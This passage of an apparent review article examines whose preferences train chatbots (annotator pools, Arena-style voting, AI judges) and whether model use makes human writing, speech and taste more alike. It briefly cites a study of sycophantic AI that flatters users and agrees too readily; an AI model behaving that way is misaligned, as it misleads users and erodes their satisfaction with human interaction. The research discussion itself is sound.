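| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | Choices not linked to individuals |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | Choices linked to individuals; 473 people in balanced US and UK samples |
| Infinity-Chat | 2,296 | 31,250 | Nationality, age, sex, ethnicity, education |
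| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | Choices linked to individuals; 2,215 people in balanced samples from five countries |

Anthropic's annotators made an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons each. The public data don't link choices to individuals, so outsiders can't check whether a few people's tastes dominate.

Jiang and colleagues recruited the Infinity-Chat annotators through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They accepted only native English speakers who had finished high school. About 85% were American, British or Canadian, 69% were white, and 66% had a university degree.

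Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, covers more languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. The sample is much broader than the earlier ones, but the dataset's release doesn't show whether any widely used chatbot has been trained on it.

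### Volunteers in public arenas

Some preference data come from people who vote for free. The best-known voting site is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the visitor votes. It uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard.

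*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voting on Arena is voluntary, so the data come only from people who chose to visit the site and chose to vote. The votes also provide little information about how voters differ. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the votes don't fit the usual assumption that each model has one score. Differences in voters' tastes could cause this, but so could the similarity between the two answers in a vote, and the Arena data can't distinguish between these explanations.

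Arena voters can influence a chatbot even if its developer never trains on their votes. Singh and colleagues, quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the one that scored best. This selection favors whatever Arena voters like.

The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, to collect preferences in French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 7, 2026, with about 89% of the material in French. Users compare two unnamed models and can also react to individual messages. After they give feedback, the site shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy used.

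The site doesn't require an account or record users' age, occupation, education or region. This protects privacy and makes it easier to take part, but it prevents researchers from reweighting the votes to match the French population. Termignon and colleagues say that users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and about 32% of prompts concern science, technology or education. A national digital-skills program was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026, which would not necessarily make its users more representative.

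A paid panel can avoid some of these problems. For the HUMAINE project, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, divided into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), each HUMAINE vote includes this demographic information, so researchers can compare the groups' preferences. They can't use the votes to learn about people in other countries.

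### Users and written rules

Ordinary users of commercial chatbots may be the largest source of feedback, and they are the least documented. A user can rate an answer or, when the product offers two, choose between them. Companies rarely disclose which users give feedback or how much weight it gets in training.

Em dash use is a small example of how hard it is to identify the source of a model's habit. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1.

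Freeburg thinks that human raters, many of them technical people used to structured writing, rewarded text with many dashes. But the paper gives no data on who the raters were, and InstructGPT's contractors don't obviously fit that description. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5 dashes per 1,000 words and the assistant version used none, which suggests that post-training can remove a habit. The comparison doesn't show whether the change came from raters' choices, example answers or a style rule. Freeburg also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had adjusted ChatGPT's em dashes in response to user preference. Users' complaints may therefore have reached the model through a decision by staff.

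Developers' rules can affect training more directly. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model compares answers using written principles, and its choices then train a reward model. The preferences here come from the people who wrote the principles. Outsiders may be able to read the principles, but they can't learn from them how often each one decided a comparison or how a model interpreted a word such as "helpful".

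How well an AI judge represents people's taste can depend on its instructions. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers that people had rated for overall quality. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the average human rating when it also scored overall quality, but 0.33 when it applied a rule about being helpful, honest and harmless. Some drop is unsurprising, because the first instruction was closer to what the people had been asked.

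### Disagreement over open-ended answers

Most preference datasets contain too few judgments of each answer to show how much people disagree. For the human part of the Infinity-Chat study, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues chose 15 varied answers to each of 50 open-ended requests and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. For each request, 25 people also compared each of ten pairs of answers. The study collected 31,250 judgments in all, made up of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

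People often disagreed about which answer was better. For some pairs, their choices were spread almost evenly from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. A dataset with one judgment per pair would record a clear winner in many of these cases.

Jiang and colleagues then tested how well automated scores correlated with the average human rating. For six leading reward models, the correlations were between 0.08 and 0.46. The researchers report that reward models and AI judges did worse on answers with similar human ratings and on answers that raters disagreed about, but the table shows that this result depends on how one selects those answers.

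| Answers compared | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 40% rated most alike within each request | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| The 40% rated most alike across all requests | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| The 60 most disputed, by spread of ratings | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| The 60 most disputed, by share outside the most common rating | 0.322 | 0.281 |

The first two subsets come from one of several methods that Jiang and colleagues tried for finding similar ratings. Any scorer would also be expected to show some decline, because there is little difference to predict when all the human averages are close together. The evidence that reward models have special trouble with contested taste is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

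The more important problem arises when two answers have the same average human rating but a reward model scores one higher. Optimization will favor that answer, however well the model's scores correlate with ratings overall. The probabilities that language models assigned to answers had an average correlation of 0.361 with human ratings, about the same as the reward models' scores. This fits the idea that raters like familiar text, though better answers may just be more predictable.

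### Human values and the answers on offer

Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared the range of human preferences with the range of models' answers. The polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries as the Community Alignment dataset. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. One was a standard answer from Llama 3.3. For most requests, two of the others expressed opposite ends of a range of values, and the third took a balanced position between them.

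The main analysis uses two ranges of values from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, might prefer a reply that affirms their faith or one that doesn't mention religion. The other range runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on individual autonomy.

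People in every country varied widely, with most near the middle. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, all 21 models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular and individualist side. Only 41% of people were at least as secular and individualist as the lowest model scores.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in variety. People chose among answers written to be far apart, while models wrote open-ended answers. Each person's score is also based on few choices. If the two ranges came up equally often, each person would answer about seven questions on each. The average for someone choosing at random among the three written positions would then typically differ from the midpoint by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores average over about three times as many questions, so chance would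 spread them out less.

However, chance doesn't explain why all the models lean the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers. The language of a request can therefore change which values the answer reflects.

The models' lean also affects what they can learn from raters. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average contained a traditional answer, so raters with traditional values would rarely have had one to choose.

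To test the effect on training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always preferred a particular value. Training on answers from 21 models barely moved a new model toward that value. They then asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values. After fine-tuning on choices among these, the new model beat its original version in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the percentages don't measure what people would prefer. But the results show that recruiting more representative raters isn't enough if the answers they compare all express similar values.

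### Are the recorded choices preferences?

A 60/40 vote among raters may come from two groups with firm tastes or from people who are nearly indifferent. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility that some raters have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other raters form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind, and may form a different one next time.

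Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the figure was 36%. One PRISM annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

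One study examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which both the prompt and the answer were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, the result doesn't mean that most PRISM ratings reflect no stable preference. The classification also requires judgment, because a changed score doesn't show why someone changed it.

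Inconsistency can also affect the aggregate ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is a reason to check the data, but not necessarily to trust the consistent raters more, because someone who gives every prompt the maximum harm score is perfectly consistent and may not be reading carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues also have not shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

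The problem may be smaller for taste than for moral questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than rating an abstract quality, and that someone who chooses the same option 75% of the time has a weak but real preference. A liking can also be real even if it changes with mood. Developers can't distinguish firm tastes from indifference with a single round of votes, but asking raters to repeat some comparisons on another day would help.

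Termignon and colleagues warn that compar:IA voters may favor answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, even when the information is no better. They cite earlier studies of length and formatting biases but haven't measured these effects in compar:IA's votes. They also note that some people may vote without reading both answers.

Some readers may vote for the longer answer because they want the extra detail or find headings and lists easier to use. Others may assume that a long answer is a careful one. Their votes look the same in the data, so a reward model trained on them will learn to score length highly whatever the reason. To find out how much of the effect is taste, researchers could ask people to use both answers for a real task and then choose again.

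### The taste of AI judges

AI judges have produced much of the newer preference data, and their taste can differ from that of human readers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 from five recent models. Without knowing who had written each story, human raters and an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, four of which appear below.

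| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. People saw little difference, except that they found the AI stories more authentic and more elaborate. For the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise were almost unrelated to people's. The judge also tended to give higher scores to text it found more predictable.

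Tutone and colleagues collected few human ratings, about 2.2 per story, from 115 volunteers, 91% of whom were native Italian speakers. The volunteers could read the stories in English or Italian, and an AI model had translated the human stories into Italian, which may have hidden some differences in style. The study used only one AI judge, Llama, which gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so those scores couldn't distinguish the better ones. Llama hadn't written any of the stories, so its preference was for AI prose in general rather than its own.

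By contrast, Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training hardly changed how strongly their two small model families favored predictable stories when acting as judges. The two studies are compatible because a judge may have favored predictable prose before post-training, or it may favor AI stories for their polish and detail. One of the two base models already slightly favored the more predictable story. A direct test would be to have the same model judge Tutone and colleagues' stories before and after post-training.

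Nik Khah and Bahreini's clearest result is that the wording of the question developers ask can change which text a model chooses. As a basic check, they had each judge compare a story with the same words in random order. When asked which was "better", every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was "more creative", both base models still did well, but every trained version failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". Most of the other trained versions tended to choose whichever text came first.

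A developer who wants more original writing could therefore make things worse by asking a small AI judge to reward creativity. Asking the judge to pick the better story avoids that problem but introduces other biases. With this prompt, the OLMo-2 judges favored shorter stories more strongly after training, while the Zephyr judges favored longer ones. These models have only 7 billion parameters, and larger judges may behave differently.

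Predictable stories aren't always worse. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality, several had plots that didn't make sense. The two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, without knowing which was which. A judge with the same preference might be favoring coherent plots.

### Which groups are over-represented?

English speakers are the most clearly over-represented group. Infinity-Chat accepted only native English speakers as annotators, 99% of PRISM's comparisons are in English, and all of Anthropic's are. Where annotators' nationalities are recorded, most are American or British, and university graduates are over-represented in Infinity-Chat. Community Alignment and compar:IA reduce the language imbalance, but together they cover only a few languages in any depth.

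Arena-style sites probably over-represent people already interested in AI. Termignon and colleagues say this about compar:IA, but without a demographic survey they can't say by how much. There is too little evidence to conclude that technical workers or younger people dominate the feedback behind commercial chatbots. Models' English answers lean secular and individualist, but this doesn't show who the raters were, since the lean could also come from web text, example answers or written rules.

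The largest gap in public information is how developers mix different sources of preferences. A developer may combine contractors' choices, users' clicks and millions of AI judgments, and the smallest source could have the most influence if the developer uses it last or gives it the most weight. To show whose taste a commercial chatbot has learned, its developer would have to publish how much each source contributed at each stage and basic information about the people behind each source.

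## Do people who use these models come to write and judge alike?

A chatbot's taste, whoever it came from, affects the wider culture only if people follow it. They could follow it in three ways. The work they produce with a model's help could become more alike, their unaided writing and speech could change afterwards, or they could come to like the same things. Most research concerns assisted work. Fewer studies track people after they stop using a model, and very few test whether people's tastes have changed.

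### Stories and ideas produced with a model's help

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Of these, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. About 88% of those with access asked for at least one idea. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

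Access to five AI-generated ideas raised the stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and by 9.0% for "usefulness", meaning suitability for the audience and for publication. The gains went mostly to writers who scored low on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated nouns. High scorers wrote well-rated stories with or without AI.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured the embedding similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised the score by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, which equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. Stories by writers with AI access were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories, which suggests that the writers anchored on those ideas.

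Doshi and Hauser compare the use of models in story writing to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using a model, but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

Later studies support the finding on average. In *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with generative AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity (d = 0.334), which publication bias did not explain. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, this means the average AI-assisted piece is more similar to the pieces it is compared with than about 63% of unaided pieces are. Their longer preprint, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), defines homogenization as "reduced diversity of meanings", so the estimate is weak evidence about style.

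Some experiments find no narrowing. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), 460 people listed creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a bottle. One group saw seven of GPT-4o's ideas for each object, a second saw seven general strategies for thinking of uses, and a third had no help. While the help was available, the three groups' ideas were about equally varied. People who saw the model's ideas may have ignored many of them, since they submitted only about five ideas per object and these were less original on average than the model's. They also saw different random selections from a pool of 20, so they had less to converge on than users who all receive a chatbot's most common answer.

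How people use the model probably matters too. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes. Someone who starts with their own plot and asks for help with the ending may keep more of their own ideas than someone who starts with the model's plot. Developers could also vary what the model offers. Readysaltedcode, in *Creative Homogenisation*, describes a 2025 study that challenged the trade-off by giving the AI several "personas" with different cultural backgrounds and thinking styles. Plot ideas from any one persona were very alike (average similarity 0.92), so the benefit would depend on different writers getting different personas.

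People can also follow a model without copying its words. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of AI autocomplete, found that the topics of the suggestions writers saw strongly predicted the topics of their essays, even after controlling for text they had accepted directly. Counting only the text writers accept would therefore understate a model's influence.

### What happens when a model edits the text

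Many people write a draft themselves and ask a model to polish it. This should preserve their ideas, but it can make their styles more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) report that when models rewrote texts, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. The paper, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts, but this result comes from an experiment with 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts.

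Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT, then compared how much the texts varied in complexity before and after. Their main table covers two instructions, one to rephrase the text and one to correct its syntax and grammar. Across three models and two kinds of text, this gives 12 comparisons. Variance fell in 11 of them, and ten of the reductions were statistically significant. Llama 3 produced the largest reduction, halving the variance in complexity of the Reddit stories when it rephrased them.

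The exception also involved Llama 3, which raised the variance of the abstracts by 23% when it corrected their grammar, although the increase was not significant at the 5% level in the main test (p = 0.066). A model can therefore make a set of texts more varied, depending on the instruction.

Rewriting changed the meaning of the texts little but weakened clues to who had written them. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from original texts, then tested them on rewritten ones. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.351 to 0.260 for age group and from 0.664 to 0.591 for political affiliation. The classifiers more often mistook writers for older people, men and Democrats. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising because classifiers usually do worse on a kind of text they were not trained on, but that would not by itself explain why the errors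 leaned the same way across different models and prompts.

No writer took part in the rewriting experiment, so nobody could reject an edit or restore a favorite phrase. The experiment therefore shows how models change a draft when the author accepts every edit.

For evidence from ordinary use, Sourati and colleagues tracked about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles from Patch and 80,000 abstracts, month by month from 2018. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of writing complexity trended downward in all three. The case that AI caused these declines differs between them:

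- Among the abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT. It then fell faster, and the estimated share of AI-written text helped to predict later declines.
- On Reddit, AI use also predicted later declines, but the statistical test used 20 months of past values to predict each month in a series of only 83. A test with so many terms and so little data can easily find patterns that would not recur.
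- On Patch, variance dropped sharply when ChatGPT came out, but AI use did not significantly predict the changes that followed.

These collections also include texts that a model may have written entirely. Adding them would lower the overall variance even if no human writer changed their style.

### The same suggestions in India and the United States

If a model's defaults fit one culture better than another, people from the second culture must change their writing more to match them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each wrote three short texts in English about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which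 they could accept with the Tab key.

The Indian participants relied on the suggestions more than the Americans did. On average, the model's words made up 53% of the Indians' texts and 42% of the Americans'. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by a smaller amount.

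Agarwal and colleagues compared texts by Indians who used AI with texts by Americans who did not, and then did the reverse, to see which group's writing had shifted. AI brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided writing, and Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians'. Both effects are small, so they only suggest that Indians' writing shifted more. The p-values also overstate the certainty of the main result, because the test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

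A classifier was also less accurate at identifying a writer's country when the writer used AI, at 83.5% compared with 90.6% without it. For the leave requests, which rarely mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indians wrote 55% of the AI-assisted requests, so always guessing "Indian" would have been nearly as accurate. The suggestions had removed most of the differences in style that the classifier relied on.

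Some of the lost differences were details of Indian life. One participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. In a text written with AI, the festival was "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Agarwal and colleagues found general descriptions like this more often among AI users.

Vocabulary changed in the opposite direction. Indians who used AI repeated fewer words within each text than Indians who wrote alone, which brought the variety of their wording up to the American level. A measure of variety within single texts would therefore not have shown that the two countries' texts had become more alike.

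The suggestions may also have affected what people called their favorites. The model's first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi, but it appeared in three texts by the 36 who had AI. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without AI and 44% with it. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that the person likes it.

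### Does the effect last when the model is gone?

Two experiments tested people again after they stopped using the model. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students at a university for a week. On the first and last days, everyone worked without ChatGPT. On the five days between, 31 used it to list uses for everyday objects and design product features, while the other 30 continued without it. A month later, all of them listed uses for a sponge, again without AI.

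Students who had ChatGPT produced more ideas that raters considered novel and useful, but most of that advantage disappeared once they worked alone. One of the paper's tables still shows a small advantage in novelty after a month. The similarity among their answers lasted longer. On the first day, answers within each group were about equally alike, with average similarities of 0.35 and 0.36. After a month, the average was 0.39 for the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 for the others.

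This is the longest follow-up among these experiments, but it used only one object and few students. Each answer also appears in many of the pairs used to calculate similarity, so a few students who happened to think alike could have raised the average.

The experiment with 460 people suggests which effects of a model's help might persist. After three rounds with or without help, everyone played Snake for a minute, then listed uses for a new object alone. The ideas of people who had earlier seen the model's ideas were no more alike than those of people who had received no help. The ideas of people who had seen its strategies were more alike and also less original. The strategies came from a standard brainstorming checklist that people can apply to any object, while a clever use for one object is little help with another.

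So people may keep using a similar method after their answers stop being similar. If so, students who used ChatGPT for five days may have learned similar ways of approaching the task, although Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The group comparison in the larger study is also limited, because the researchers simulated groups by repeatedly drawing seven ideas at random and tested people only minutes after the help had ended.

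### Words in speech

Unscripted speech is useful for studying changes in unaided language because people cannot paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labeled as spontaneous. They identified words that ChatGPT adds when it edits human writing, such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous", then measured how often speakers used them before and after ChatGPT's release.

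A word can become more popular for other reasons, so the researchers estimated how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT. They did this with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. The table shows the use of "delve" relative to this estimate.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
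|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all topics | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, use of "delve" fell slightly over the earlier period. The increase was therefore concentrated among speakers who probably used ChatGPT early and often, and it did not last. The later decline began around the time OpenAI made a newer model free and the public was learning to associate the word with AI, so some speakers may have been avoiding it.

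Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight became less common. Yakura and colleagues consider 13 of the increases and two of the decreases statistically credible. Unlike "delve", words such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

This is good evidence that models have influenced how some people talk, but weaker evidence of homogenization. A speaker who adds "delve" to "explore" and "examine" has a larger vocabulary. Speech becomes less varied only if the favored words replace others, and the podcast study does not measure that.

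Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot could produce such a change. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

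The chatbot caused this difference, because the researchers assigned the words at random. But people also pick up words from human partners, and the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot's influence is stronger or lasts beyond one session. The game also didn't push everyone toward the same word, since some people learned "mug" and others "cup". Chatbots would do that only if the ones people use favored the same words, as ChatGPT's early versions did with "delve".

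### Words in the news

To see whether the change extends beyond English, Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and had it write the endings. Comparing the model's endings with the originals showed which words it overuses. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

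Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused content words appeared in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average change of +15.1%. A comparison set of words that the model and human writers use about equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words' frequency rose by 88.9% in Romanian, 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell by between 22% and 33% in Persian, Japanese and Korean.

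Counting the top 50 words instead of the top 20 lowers the average to 9.9%. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed from year to year, and Juzek lacked the sentence-level information needed to correct for this. Many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT.

Unlike unscripted speech, a news article may contain sentences written by a model. The increase could therefore come from AI-written articles, from journalists who accept a model's edits, or from journalists who have picked up its vocabulary. Only the last would be a change in people's unaided writing, and word counts can't distinguish between the three.

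Juzek also does not conclude that languages or writers have become more alike overall, and cites an earlier study of English news which found that words models favor had become more common but found no clear evidence of homogenization. People who use different chatbots may also pick up different words, since the overuse scores for GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.85 with those for a Claude model but only 0.46 with those for a Gemini model.

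### Do people come to like the same things?

The least tested of the three questions is whether people's tastes change. To test this directly, researchers would record what a group of people like, expose some of them to a model's work for weeks or months, and then ask the whole group again using unfamiliar, unlabeled examples. They would also need to check whether the exposed people agreed with each other more than before, since a group's tastes can change without becoming more uniform.

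The closest experiments cover parts of this design. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw eight applicants with AI-generated faces, chosen because earlier raters found them very attractive. Others saw eight ordinary photographs or retouched versions of them. All participants also evaluated the same 12 applicants, whose photographs showed real people.

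Participants who had seen the AI faces would have interviewed fewer of these 12 than participants who had seen ordinary photographs (72.5% compared with 77.4%), and rated them as less trustworthy. Seeing the retouched photographs had no such effect.

Exposure therefore changed how people judged others, at least within a single session, but it may not have changed their taste. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that an average face looks less attractive after a run of beautiful ones, and this contrast can occur even if a person's idea of beauty stays the same. The AI faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary photographs, and the retouching was mild. Equally attractive photographs of real people might have had the same effect. Alvero and colleagues also did not test whether the participants' judgments became more alike.

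*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* includes another before-and-after test. One hundred people judged which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, before and after viewing either pictures from Stable Diffusion or abstract fractals. The test measures beliefs about who holds a job, which can change even if people's taste in images does not.

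A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), ran for three weeks and 12 sessions. It found that using AI which flatters people and agrees with them too readily made interacting with other people seem harder and less satisfying. This suggests that regular use of a model can change what people find satisfying elsewhere. But the study concerned conversation, not prose or pictures, and finding other people less satisfying doesn't mean that users agree more about what is good.

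Doshi and Hauser's study offers a smaller hint. Its readers enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more, and when writers could use five AI ideas, readers were more likely to say that a story had changed what they expected of future stories. The readers answered immediately after reading, and the study didn't track what they chose to read next.

Many more studies measure what people like on a single occasion. In a public online test, 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and were asked to name a favorite. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) reports that 47% of those most hostile to AI art chose an AI-generated picture, compared with 60% of those most favorable to it. Many believed a person had made their favorite. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, viewers who saw no labels preferred AI-generated artworks to human paintings in similar styles.

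These results show that AI pictures can suit tastes people already have, as expected if developers trained the generators to please people, but they can't show that the pictures created those tastes. The 2025 review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* lists as an open question whether extensive exposure to newer AI images would change people's assumptions about what AI art looks like.

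Even the direction of any change is uncertain. Juzek suggests that repeated exposure could make words that models overuse feel more natural and acceptable, but experience can also make readers more critical. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared ordinary college-educated readers with readers who had graduate training in creative writing. When the AI passages came from prompting alone, the trained readers' estimated chance of preferring one fell from about 69% to 31% as the passage became easier for software to identify as AI-written. The more easily identified passages also tended to contain more clichés. The other readers' preferences changed much less, and it is unclear whether years of reading chatbot prose would make them more comfortable with its clichés or as tired of them as the trained readers were.

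## Do the tastes of today's users and models train the next models?

The habits of one generation of models can reach the next in three ways. Text and pictures made by models end up on the web, where developers collect training data. People who have read a lot of model output also rate new answers, so if the reading has changed what they like, their ratings carry that change into later preference training. Finally, developers use existing models to write supervised fine-tuning examples or judge answers, which passes on habits without involving users.

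The spread through the web is the easier of the two to measure. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After correcting for AI detectors' errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

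The 24% figure doesn't measure how much training text comes from models, because it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, and because developers filter what they collect. The figure was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer who favors well-known sites will collect less text that a model wrote or edited.

The effect on raters is harder to establish. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's judgments changed between sessions and that, in three of four settings, models trained on some participants' earlier answers grew less accurate over time. But people change their minds for many reasons besides AI. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a model trained on two-year-old preference data still consistently beat its base model, which suggests that much of what people like in an answer had stayed the same.

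Researchers sometimes infer a closed loop from evidence about its parts. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), for example, cites studies in which training on synthetic text reduced models' variety, and others in which models made users' work more alike, as suggesting "the emergence of a feedback loop". Both findings could be true without a loop, for instance if developers filter most of the users' work out of the training data. Formal models help by specifying what else must happen for a loop to form.

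### How users and a model count the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al.) presents the best-known formal model, in which a group of users and one AI model all try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user takes a new, noisy measurement, then tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result. Each user then combines the broadcast with their own measurements, without ever talking to other users.

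Confidence here means precision, the inverse of variance. Under Bayes' rule, someone who combines two estimates should weight each by its precision and add the precisions, but only if the estimates rest on separate evidence. The users assume that the model's estimate is independent of theirs, but it already includes their earlier reports. They therefore count that evidence twice, report their inflated confidence to the model, and count it again when the model sends it back.

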